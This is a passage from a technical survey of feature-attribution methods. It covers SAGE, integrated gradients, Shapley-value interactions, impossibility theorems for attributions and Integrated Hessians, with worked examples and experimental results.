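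This fixes two faults of averaging ordinary IG scores. The scores now add up to the reduction in mean loss from the baseline, and a feature gets credit for making predictions more accurate rather than for changing them. However, the method requires the true answers, and the scores still depend on the baseline. For XOR, written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) predicts 0 and has a mean loss of 0.5, so each switch gets 0.25. The baseline (½, ½) predicts ½ and has a mean loss of 0.25, so each switch gets 0.125, as in SAGE, but no real switch can be half on. With either baseline, the scores don't show that the switches work only together.

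The calculation is practical for large datasets because the average and the integral can be taken in either order. *Greedy PIG* (2023), a variant of IG that selects features in rounds, uses this to avoid explaining every example separately. It divides 150,000 batches of 512 examples among 39 points on the line and averages the gradient of the loss over about 3,846 batches at each point.

Lelièvre and Chen's scores add up to the correlation between predictions and true answers. They also tried replacing IG with Shapley values relative to a baseline. The results did not differ significantly, so they recommend IG, which requires much less computation.

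### How SAGE performed in experiments

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with simpler methods on five datasets: bank marketing (16 features), bike rentals (12), credit quality (20), breast cancer subtypes (50 genes) and MNIST handwritten digits (784 pixels). They drew 5,000 random subsets of the features, or 1,500 for MNIST, and trained a new model on each. Then they measured the correlation between the summed importance of each subset's features and the performance of the model trained on them.

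| Method | Bank | Bike | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Retraining without a feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |
| Training on one feature alone | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |

SAGE was best or close to best on every dataset, but it never differed from permutation importance by more than 0.003. Retraining clearly failed on the datasets with more features. Removing one pixel of a digit barely affects a retrained network, so the scores from retraining are mostly noise.

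Other tests showed larger differences between the methods. When the researchers retrained MNIST models on only each method's highest-ranked pixels, those from SAGE gave the best accuracy, although training on single pixels was better at finding useless pixels. SAGE also helped locate corrupted data. After the researchers shifted the month by one in the bank dataset, or changed the unit of call duration from minutes to seconds or hours, the affected feature's score changed visibly.

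Estimating SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining each example until its scores converged and then averaging the scores. This comparison somewhat overstates SAGE's advantage, because rougher scores for each example would also have given a good average.

### Conditional and marginal sampling

The definition of predictive power doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown features. Conditional sampling draws values that fit the known ones, so a house with ten rooms gets a large floor area. Marginal sampling takes values from random examples and ignores the known features, so the same house might get the floor area of a studio flat. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling but use marginal sampling in their experiments because the conditional distributions are hard to estimate. They regard the unrealistic inputs that marginal sampling produces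 as a drawback.

Conditional and marginal SAGE can give different values when features are correlated. If a model uses only the first of two identical columns, conditional SAGE gives each column 0.125, while marginal SAGE gives the first 0.25 and the second 0. Conditional SAGE can therefore assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues demonstrate this with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6, where the answer depends on only one of them. If the answer equals the relevant feature, which has a variance of 1, and a perfect model is scored by squared error, then knowing the irrelevant feature alone reduces the loss by 0.6² = 0.36. Adding it once the relevant feature is known reduces the loss no further, so its conditional SAGE score is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18, and the relevant feature's score is 0.82.

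They argue that this makes conditional SAGE unsuitable for scientific discovery, and propose a minimal requirement: a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the answer beyond what all the other features provide. Conditional SAGE and training on one feature alone fail this requirement. Retraining, permutation importance and marginal SAGE meet it for an ideal model, because such a model ignores features that add no information. In tests on simulated data and bike rentals, the failing methods assigned importance to features that the other methods scored near zero.

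Under this requirement, two identical columns would both have to score zero, because neither adds information beyond the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates first.

Real models also fall short of the ideal. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) give an example in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for feature importance. The example has four features, the answer is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. A random forest learned to rely slightly on x₂, whose permutation importance was 0.15, compared with 6.67 for x₁ and 1.82 for x₃. When they replaced x₂ with values consistent with the other features, its importance fell to 0.004 and was not significantly different from zero.

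Researchers disagree about whether one kind of sampling is right in general. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it treats correlation as causation. Marginal sampling corresponds to intervening on the model's inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the question. Their experiments use Shapley values of the model's output instead of its loss, but both require the same choice.

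One of their experiments concerned people who had been refused a loan and wanted to know what to change. The researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked the features for each applicant, and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. Using the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more, because changing a feature the model does not use has no effect on its prediction.

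The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model had dropped. This is consistent with the objection of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, since a search that spreads credit among correlated genes is less likely to miss relevant genes but more likely to include irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal values worked better when the model itself spread weight across correlated genes.

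Conditional scores can also help check for discrimination. With marginal sampling, race scores zero if the model does not take it as an input, even if the model relies on postcodes that correlate with race. Conditional sampling can expose this indirect link, though a nonzero score does not prove that the model discriminates.

Realism and ease of understanding may also conflict. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared variants of Shapley values. One variant draws every missing feature independently, so its inputs are even less realistic than those from ordinary marginal sampling. The analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest.

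### Uncertainty and averaging models before explaining them

An importance score can describe one trained model, the models that a training method tends to produce, or the relationship in the data. Burk and colleagues stress that each target needs a different measure of uncertainty. SAGE's standard errors measure the variation from randomly sampling examples and feature orders for one trained model, not how much the scores would change after retraining. Burk and colleagues leave SAGE's intervals out of their statistical tests because nobody has established how often they contain the true value.

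To account for variation between retrained models, users can split the data repeatedly, train a model on each split and compare the scores. The splits share training examples, so ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. Burk and colleagues include a correction that widens them, but the corrected intervals are still imperfect, and researchers have tested them mainly for permutation importance.

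An unimportant feature can also get a statistically significant score. In the four-feature example, x₄ is unrelated to the answer. Retraining without it gave a score of 0.004, compared with 0.75 for x₁, but the p-value was about 10⁻³³. The test compared two particular random forests on one test set, and with enough examples it can detect a tiny difference between them.

Models with similar accuracy can rank features differently, so researchers often train several. They can average the models' importance scores, or average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining the combined model is better for retraining and SAGE. The error in these scores depends mainly on how far the models fall short of the best possible one, and combining the models reduces that shortfall while averaging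 their scores does not.

For retraining with squared error, they derive an approximate relation between the two errors:

error with combined model ≈ error with averaged scores × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.55 of its former size, apart from the error due to the limited test data. Permutation importance benefits much less, because it evaluates the same model before and after shuffling, so most of the model's own error cancels.

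Paillard and colleagues confirmed this pattern on three simulated problems where they could estimate the correct scores from very large samples. They also predicted body-mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Retraining importance for the combined model highlighted two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. With averaged scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The correct scores for the Biobank data are unknown, so the support for this result comes from earlier biological research on the proteins.

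Ordinary IG is linear, so averaging the models' predictions and then computing attributions gives exactly the same result as averaging the individual models' attributions. This is not true for IG of the loss, because the squared error of an average prediction is not the average of the squared errors.

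## How integrated gradients divides a joint effect among single features

By completeness, the scores from integrated gradients (IG) add up to the whole change in the output, including any part that comes from features acting together. IG has no score for a pair of features, so it includes this joint part in the scores of single features. The scores alone are not enough to separate it out.

### Four switch functions, two sets of scores

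We return to AND, OR, AVERAGE and XOR, with both switches off in the baseline and on in the input. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). Each switch changes by 1, so its IG score is its average gradient along the line.

| Function | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient on the line | IG score of x₁ | IG score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₂ | α | ½ | ½ |
| OR | 1 − x₂ | 1 − α | ½ | ½ |
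| AVERAGE | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| XOR | 1 − 2x₂ | 1 − 2α | 0 | 0 |

Along the line, the gradient rises from 0 to 1 for AND, falls from 1 to 0 for OR and stays at ½ for AVERAGE. These changes reflect the interaction, but averaging the gradient discards them. Integrated Hessians, described in the next section, uses second derivatives to measure them directly.

Integrated gradients gives the two XOR features scores of (0, 0), the same scores they get at the baseline. A user therefore cannot tell from the scores whether two strong effects cancelled out or neither feature changed.

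All four functions have the form f = bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, where b and c are the main effects at (1, 1) and d is the interaction. The IG scores are b + d/2 and c + d/2, and two scores cannot determine three numbers. In fact every function of the form

f = ½(1 − d)(x₁ + x₂) + dx₁x₂

gets ½ for each switch, whatever the value of d. AND has d = 1, AVERAGE has d = 0 and OR has d = −1. With d = 100, turning on one switch alone lowers the output by 49.5, and the scores at (1, 1) are still ½ and ½.

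Explaining more inputs would help. At (1, 0), the score of x₁ is b, which is 0 for AND, ½ for AVERAGE and 1 for OR. But n switches have 2ⁿ combinations, so explaining every combination of 20 switches would take more than a million explanations.

### Splitting a function into synergies

The split into main effects and an interaction works for any number of features, including continuous ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, define a synergy of a set of features as a function that varies with exactly those features and equals zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. They prove that every function splits in exactly one way into a constant and synergies of different sets of features, where a main effect is the synergy of a single feature.

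To find the synergies, start with the smallest sets and subtract what they already explain:

φ_S(x) = F(x_S) − Σ φ_T(x), summed over all smaller subsets T of S

Here x_S is the input with every feature outside S reset to its baseline value. The synergy of the empty set is the output at the baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with F = a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² and a baseline of (0, 0):

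1. With both features at the baseline, F = a. This is the constant.
2. With only x₁ free to vary, F = a + bx₁². Subtracting a leaves bx₁², the synergy of x₁ alone.
3. With only x₂ free, the same subtraction leaves c sin x₂.
4. With both free, subtracting all three earlier results leaves dx₁x₂², the synergy of the pair.

For two features, step 4 is the pairwise interaction formula. For three features, writing out all the subtractions gives

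F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)

where the brackets list the features that have their input values. The sign alternates with the size of the set.

John Harsanyi used the same calculation in 1963 for cooperative games, in which each player is either in or out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extended it to continuous inputs and showed that it is the only complete account of interactions that meets a few modest conditions. For example, a feature with no effect can't be part of any interaction, and a set of features has no interaction if changing them has no effect while all the others are at the baseline.

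This second condition treats the baseline as the absence of a feature, so the synergies, like the IG scores, depend on the baseline. The product x₁x₂ is pure interaction relative to (0, 0). Relative to (1, 0), it splits into a main effect, x₂, and an interaction, (x₁ − 1)x₂. At the input (1, 1), the interaction is 0 and the main effect is 1, which is why IG gave x₂ all the credit with that baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that baseline methods may be unsuitable if no input convincingly represents absence.

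### The share of each feature

Because IG is linear, its scores for a function are the sums of its scores for the synergies. A single-feature synergy goes entirely to its feature. For larger sets, the simplest case is a product of powers,

F(x) = x₁^m₁ × x₂^m₂ × … × xₙ^mₙ

with a baseline of zero. Let M be the sum of all the powers. The gradient for xᵢ is mᵢF(x)/xᵢ. At the point αx on the line, every feature is multiplied by α, and the gradient has one power fewer than F, so it equals α^(M−1) × mᵢF(x)/xᵢ. Multiplying by the feature's change, xᵢ, and integrating gives

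IGᵢ = mᵢF(x) × ∫₀¹ α^(M−1) dα = (mᵢ/M) × F(x)

Each feature therefore gets a share proportional to its power. In the example above, the pair's synergy dx₁x₂² has powers 1 and 2, so a third goes to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The full score of x₁ is bx₁² + ⅓dx₁x₂², and the full score of x₂ is c sin x₂ + ⅔dx₁x₂². For a baseline other than zero, the same rule applies to powers of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The rule also applies to functions that are not themselves products, because a Taylor series writes a smooth function as a sum of products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, IG is the only linear method that divides products this way and whose scores for the series converge to its scores for the function. ReLU networks are not analytic because ReLU has a kink, but replacing ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus approximates them as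 closely as desired.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) derived the same rule from the Taylor series and worked out the corresponding rules for 13 other methods. They found that the methods differ mainly in how they allocate main effects and interactions.

### Proportional and equal shares

The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among its features, whatever the form of the function. It and integrated gradients agree on the four switch functions, where every power is 1, but can differ widely on other functions.

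| Function (baseline 0) | Input | Output | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| x₁x₂² | (1, 1) | 1 | ⅓ and ⅔ | ½ and ½ |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | (2, 2) | 2¹⁰¹ | 100/101 and 1/101 of the output | half the output each |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to argue for IG. They call the equal split "unsophisticated" because it ignores how the function combines the two inputs. The Shapley value uses only the outputs with each feature at its baseline or input value, and those outputs don't show the power of 100.

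However, proportional shares depend on how the dataset encodes a feature. If it contained u = x₁¹⁰⁰ instead of x₁, the model would be ux₂. Its output would be the same for every example, but IG would give each feature half. The Shapley value is the same in both versions. Switching a column from a length to an area, or from a number to its logarithm, can therefore change the IG scores even if every prediction stays the same.

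The smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), is a harder case for IG. At (1, 3) the whole output is interaction, yet IG gives x₂ zero credit, even though resetting x₂ to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0. A zero from IG therefore does not show that a feature plays no part in an interaction. A small change in the inputs can also move all the credit from one feature to the other. IG gives it all to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all to x₂ at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley values stay at about ½ each.

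Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair allocation. A main effect should go entirely to its own feature, an interaction should go only to the features involved, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. IG and the Shapley value both satisfy all three, so the principles give no basis for choosing between them.

Occlusion, which resets one feature to its baseline and records the fall in the output, violates the third principle because it gives the full interaction to every member of the set. Deng and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a study room with the function 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp. These add up to 9, but the output is 5. The Shapley value and IG both give 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔.

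Yet this double counting preserves information that the fair methods lose. At (1, 1), occlusion gives each switch 1 for AND, 0 for OR, ½ for AVERAGE and −1 for XOR, so the four functions get different scores. With more features, an occlusion score combines all the interactions that involve a feature, and separating them requires scores for pairs and larger sets of features.

### What a score reveals about one feature

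Scores can mislead even if a model has no interactions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the decision, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Both answers depend on how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no one can reliably answer such questions from IG or SHAP scores without knowing more about the model.

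They frame the problem as a hypothesis test between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user applies some rule that turns the attributions into a verdict. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts "rises", in the least favourable model for which that is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly concludes "falls", again in the least favourable model. The theorem states that for every rule

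specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and a rule that always answers "rises" achieves 1 + 0. So no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than one that ignores them.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, the method also scores each feature as if its own function were the whole model. IG and SHAP meet both conditions.
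- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that interest the user.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the example and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Functions of one feature are enough to show why the scores fail. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2.

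| Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output from 0.8 to 1.2 | Behaviour near the input | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | rises | 1 |
| 1.25x | 1 | flat | 1 |
| 1.5x | 2 − x | falls | 1 |
| 1 − 0.25x | x | rises | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, and a function with that score can have any slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea in their general proof. For each feature, they construct a function with the desired behaviour near the example, then adjust its slope farther away until the score reaches the value they choose. Adding these functions together gives a model with no interactions, so interaction scores would not solve the problem.

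For small enough changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer in all four rows. IG can fail however small the range is, because its score still depends on the output at a distant baseline. This dependence lets IG credit a saturated feature for the total rise in output since the baseline, but readers can't tell from that total that the output is now flat.

Bilodeau and colleagues also find failures outside the least favourable models, in simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1, and two equally weighted baselines, −0.8 and 0.8, the average score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive if a is above 2.78. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. Score and slope therefore have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. Across the whole family of cases they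 consider, the figure is between 25% and 50%.

### Tests on eight datasets

Training on real data might make networks better behaved than the theorem allows for. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein locations in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset. The classifiers for the tables reached average accuracies of 80% to 100%, and those for the images 80% to 99%.

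For each network, they took 20 test examples and made 20 copies of each example for every feature tested, changing that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images they tested a sample of ten pixels. The outputs for these copies gave the correct answers to two questions:

- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature, more than in 80% of comparable cases?

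They then tried to answer the first question from the size and sign of the score, and the second from its size alone, using 40 different thresholds.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did much better on some of the tabular datasets: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for such copies). On images, all the methods were near chance. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

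For IG, a baseline of all zeros, which was the average of the data in the tables, generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Part of the reason may be how the test used the scores. In a linear model, a feature below its average can get a negative score even though raising it raises the output, and that score would give the wrong answer in the test. This problem disappears with the minimum baseline because no feature can be below it. Dividing each score by the feature's change from the baseline would also have fixed it, so the results for the first question probably understate what a careful user could learn from IG. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every possible rule for interpreting the scores.

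### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near an example, a user can vary the feature's value at random within the range of interest, run the model each time, and see whether the output changes.

The number of runs needed depends on how sharply the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the feature, the range is 0.05 wide, and the user wants to detect any effect that reaches 0.01. If the output differs from its original value by 0.01 at some point, it must also differ at every point less than 0.01 away. These points form an interval 0.02 wide, so each random run has a 40% chance of landing in it, and five runs find the effect with a probability of 92%. If the point is at the edge of the range, the interval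 is half as wide, and the user needs about 11 runs for a probability above 90%.

For a group of features that change together, such as ten pixels under a watermark, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Finding the effect 90% of the time takes about 22,000 runs, close to Bilodeau and colleagues' rough figure of 20,000. With 20 features, it takes about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Direct queries are therefore practical for a question about one feature but not for an open-ended search across a whole image.

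### How much the theorem rules out

The main objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case in a very large class of models. A user who knows that a model is linear can read its behaviour exactly from the scores. Trained networks fall somewhere between linear models and arbitrary functions, and the theorem does not establish where. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still works if the models' slopes have a fixed upper limit, so ruling out sudden jumps is not enough to avoid the result.

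Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, look for restrictions on the model that make an explanation informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. A plain gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope, because the function could have the reported gradient at one point and behave differently a tiny distance away. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

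Günther and colleagues' results for SHAP follow the same pattern. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but uninformative when depth is unlimited. It is uninformative even for sums of arbitrarily deep one-feature trees, although it correctly recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum. A correct contribution at one value of a feature does not restrict the function's behavior at other values. Günther and colleagues did not prove a theorem of this kind for IG.

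They suggest publishing information about a model's stability with its explanations. They think the lack of a guarantee may matter little for exploring data or debugging code, where people can check a lead by other means. It matters more when someone relies on the explanation itself, as in a legal dispute over an automated decision.

IG's defenders can also reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Its scores divide the difference between two outputs, and the theorem does not make that division wrong. But people do use attributions to infer the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

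The assumption about the baseline also allows an exception. If the baseline differs from the input in only one feature, and only by the amount that interests the user, completeness makes the IG score equal to the change in the output. This answer is correct, but the user could also get it from two ordinary runs of the model.

### Features that carry shared information

IG can also give importance to a suppressor, a feature that has no statistical association with the answer but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise measured separately, and the answer is the signal. The model x₁ − x₂ then gives the answer exactly. With a baseline of 0, IG gives x₂ a score of −x₂, although x₂ is not associated with the answer. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the Shapley value, LIME and permutation importance also give importance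 to suppressors. IG's score for x₂ describes the model correctly, since the model uses x₂, but a doctor who took it as evidence that x₂ is linked to a disease would be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one training run to the next.

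## Integrated Hessians: pairwise interactions from second derivatives

In the AND function, the gradient for one switch rises along the line from baseline to input because the other switch is also turning on. A second derivative directly measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as another feature changes, and the Hessian is the table of these derivatives for all pairs of features. In 2020, Janizek and colleagues used the Hessian to extend integrated gradients (IG) from single features to pairs, and called the result Integrated Hessians.

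Computing the Hessian only at the input would bring back the saturation problem. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found that its output was flat around every data point, so all the second derivatives there were zero even though the switches interact. Integrated Hessians solves this the same way integrated gradients does, by adding up values along the line from the baseline to the input.

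### Applying IG to its own scores

IG gives feature i a score for each input, so the score is itself a function of the input, IGᵢ(x). IG can therefore explain this function too, by dividing the score of feature i among all the features. The share of feature j is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGⱼ applied to IGᵢ, at x

For two different features and a network f, the formula follows in three steps:

1. Differentiate IGᵢ with respect to xⱼ. When the input moves, the point at fraction α of the line moves only α times as far, so the second derivative at that point is multiplied by α.
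2. Evaluate the result at each point x′ + β(x − x′) on the line, where β runs from 0 to 1. The change in feature i is then only β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and α(x − x′) becomes αβ(x − x′).
3. Average over β and multiply by the change in feature j.

This gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

When i and j are the same feature, xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of the first integral, and the product rule adds a term with the ordinary gradient:

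Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

Despite the double integral, the method uses only points on IG's straight line, because αβ also lies between 0 and 1. It weights these points unevenly, and in the formula for pairs, about 60% of the weight falls on the half of the line nearer the baseline.

Completeness carries over from IG. The shares of feature i's score add up to that score, and all the Γ values together add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness. It also gives the term Γᵢᵢ a meaning:

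Γᵢᵢ = IGᵢ − (sum of Γᵢⱼ over all other features j)

They interpret Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i, since it is what remains of the feature's IG score after subtracting its interactions. Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ if the second derivatives are continuous. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) applies the same operation a third time to score triples of features.

In practice, we approximate the double integral with a sum over a grid of values of α and β. Janizek and colleagues generally needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50, to satisfy completeness approximately. With so few points, their placement matters. For AND, a 7-by-7 grid that uses the end of each step, as in their printed formula, gives Γ₁₂ = 0.33. Using the midpoints instead gives exactly the correct value, 0.25.

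### The four switch functions

Published scores for the same pair of features can differ by a factor of two because Janizek and colleagues score Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ separately, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add them into one score.

In AND, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and αβ averages ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each ¼ and the pair scores ½. Each switch has an IG score of ½, and subtracting ¼ leaves a main effect of ¼. The same calculation for the other functions, with the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) and both orders added, gives these scores:

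| Function | IG score of each switch | Pair score | Main effect of each switch | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | +½ | ¼ | +1 |
| OR | ½ | −½ | ¾ | −1 |
| AVERAGE | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | ½ | −2 |

The method separates AND, OR and AVERAGE, which IG could not. It also distinguishes XOR with both switches on from XOR with both off, since every score is zero when both are off. But each pair score is only half of the actual interaction, and the other half is counted in the main effects. For example, neither switch in AND does anything alone, yet each gets a main effect of ¼.

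### Why half of the interaction goes missing

IG divides a product among its features, and Integrated Hessians makes this division twice. The first division gives x₁ and x₂ half of x₁x₂ each. x₁'s half is still a product of both features, so the second division splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. The same happens to x₂'s half. This leaves four equal parts, two of which count as main effects.

For a product of powers, with mᵢ the power of feature i and M the sum of all the powers, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the shares as

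pair i, j: 2mᵢmⱼ/M²        main effect of i: mᵢ²/M²

For x₁x₂², the pair gets 4/9, x₁ gets 1/9 and x₂ gets 4/9. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the pair gets 2% and the main effect of x₁ gets 98%, although x₁ has no effect when x₂ is at its baseline of zero. No single factor corrects the pair's score, because the right factor is 2 for x₁x₂, 2.25 for x₁x₂² and about 51 for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

The leak also appears in a trained network. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) applied Integrated Hessians to a simple transformer that adds integers. The method found the interaction between a minus sign and the number after it, but also gave the minus sign a main effect, which should be zero because a minus sign changes nothing until the number is known.

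Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that prevents this. It first finds the synergies of single features and pairs by subtraction, as in the previous section, and assigns each one entirely to its own feature or pair. It then applies Integrated Hessians only to what is left:

IH*_T(x) = φ_T(x) + IH_T(F − sum of all synergies of one or two features)

where T is a feature or a pair, φ_T is its synergy and F is the network. The pair scores for AND, OR, AVERAGE and XOR become +1, −1, 0 and −2, and each switch's main effect becomes 0, 1, ½ and 1.

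With only two features, nothing is left after the subtraction, so the augmented score is the pairwise interaction formula, which takes four runs of the network and no derivatives. With more features, the subtraction needs the output for each feature alone and each pair alone, or about 125,000 runs for 500 features. Interactions among three or more features are still partly credited to single features. For the product x₁x₂x₃, each pair gets 2/9 and each single feature gets 1/9. Sum of Powers, another method from the same paper, gives ⅓ to each pair and nothing to single features.

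Baniecki and colleagues avoid second derivatives by measuring how a feature's IG score changes as other features change from their baseline to their actual values. The main effect of feature i is its IG score when i has its actual value and all other features are at the baseline. They then switch the other features to their actual values in different orders, and the influence of j on i is the average change in the score of i when j is switched. In AND, the score of x₁ is 0 when x₂ is off and ½ when x₂ is on, so the main effect of x₁ is 0 and the influence of x₂ on x₁ is ½. The influence of x₁ on x₂ is also ½, and the two influences add up to the full interaction of 1.

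The contributions in the two directions can differ. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), x₂ contributes ⅓ to the score of x₁, and x₁ contributes ⅔ to the score of x₂. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two contributions always add up to the Sum of Powers score. The drawback is that the network must run on many partly masked inputs.

Theorem 1 in the 2020 preprint by Janizek and colleagues concerns the number of grid points needed for a given accuracy, not whether Integrated Hessians is the only method with its properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved a uniqueness result similar to theirs for IG. They showed that, on analytic functions, Integrated Hessians is the only linear method that meets their condition on Taylor series and divides products by the rule above. Because this result assumes the rule, it gives no reason to prefer that rule to another.

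### ReLU networks have no curvature to measure

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. The slope is constant within each piece, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and they do not exist at the bends. The double-integral formula therefore gives every pair of features a score of zero.

For example, a network with a single ReLU can compute OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each switch is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 afterwards. The whole interaction comes from the bend at the halfway point, which the formula counts as zero.

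Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation:

softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(bz))/b

(Their preprint mistakenly has a minus sign in the exponent.) Softplus follows the same shape as ReLU but with a rounded corner, which becomes sharper as b increases. The trained weights stay the same, so no retraining is needed. In the OR network, the pair score approaches −0.35 as b grows. Applying IG to the exact IG score of the ReLU network also gives −0.35. The zero arose because the double-integral formula moves a derivative inside an integral, which is not valid when the slope jumps.

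This pair score differs from the −½ in the table, although both versions of OR give the same outputs for the four binary inputs. Like IG, Integrated Hessians depends on how the network behaves between those inputs.

One drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one in use. At ReLU's corner, softplus is too high by 0.693/b, which is 0.07 for b = 10 and 0.69 for b = 1, and these differences can accumulate over many units. However, Janizek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs or its first-order attributions.

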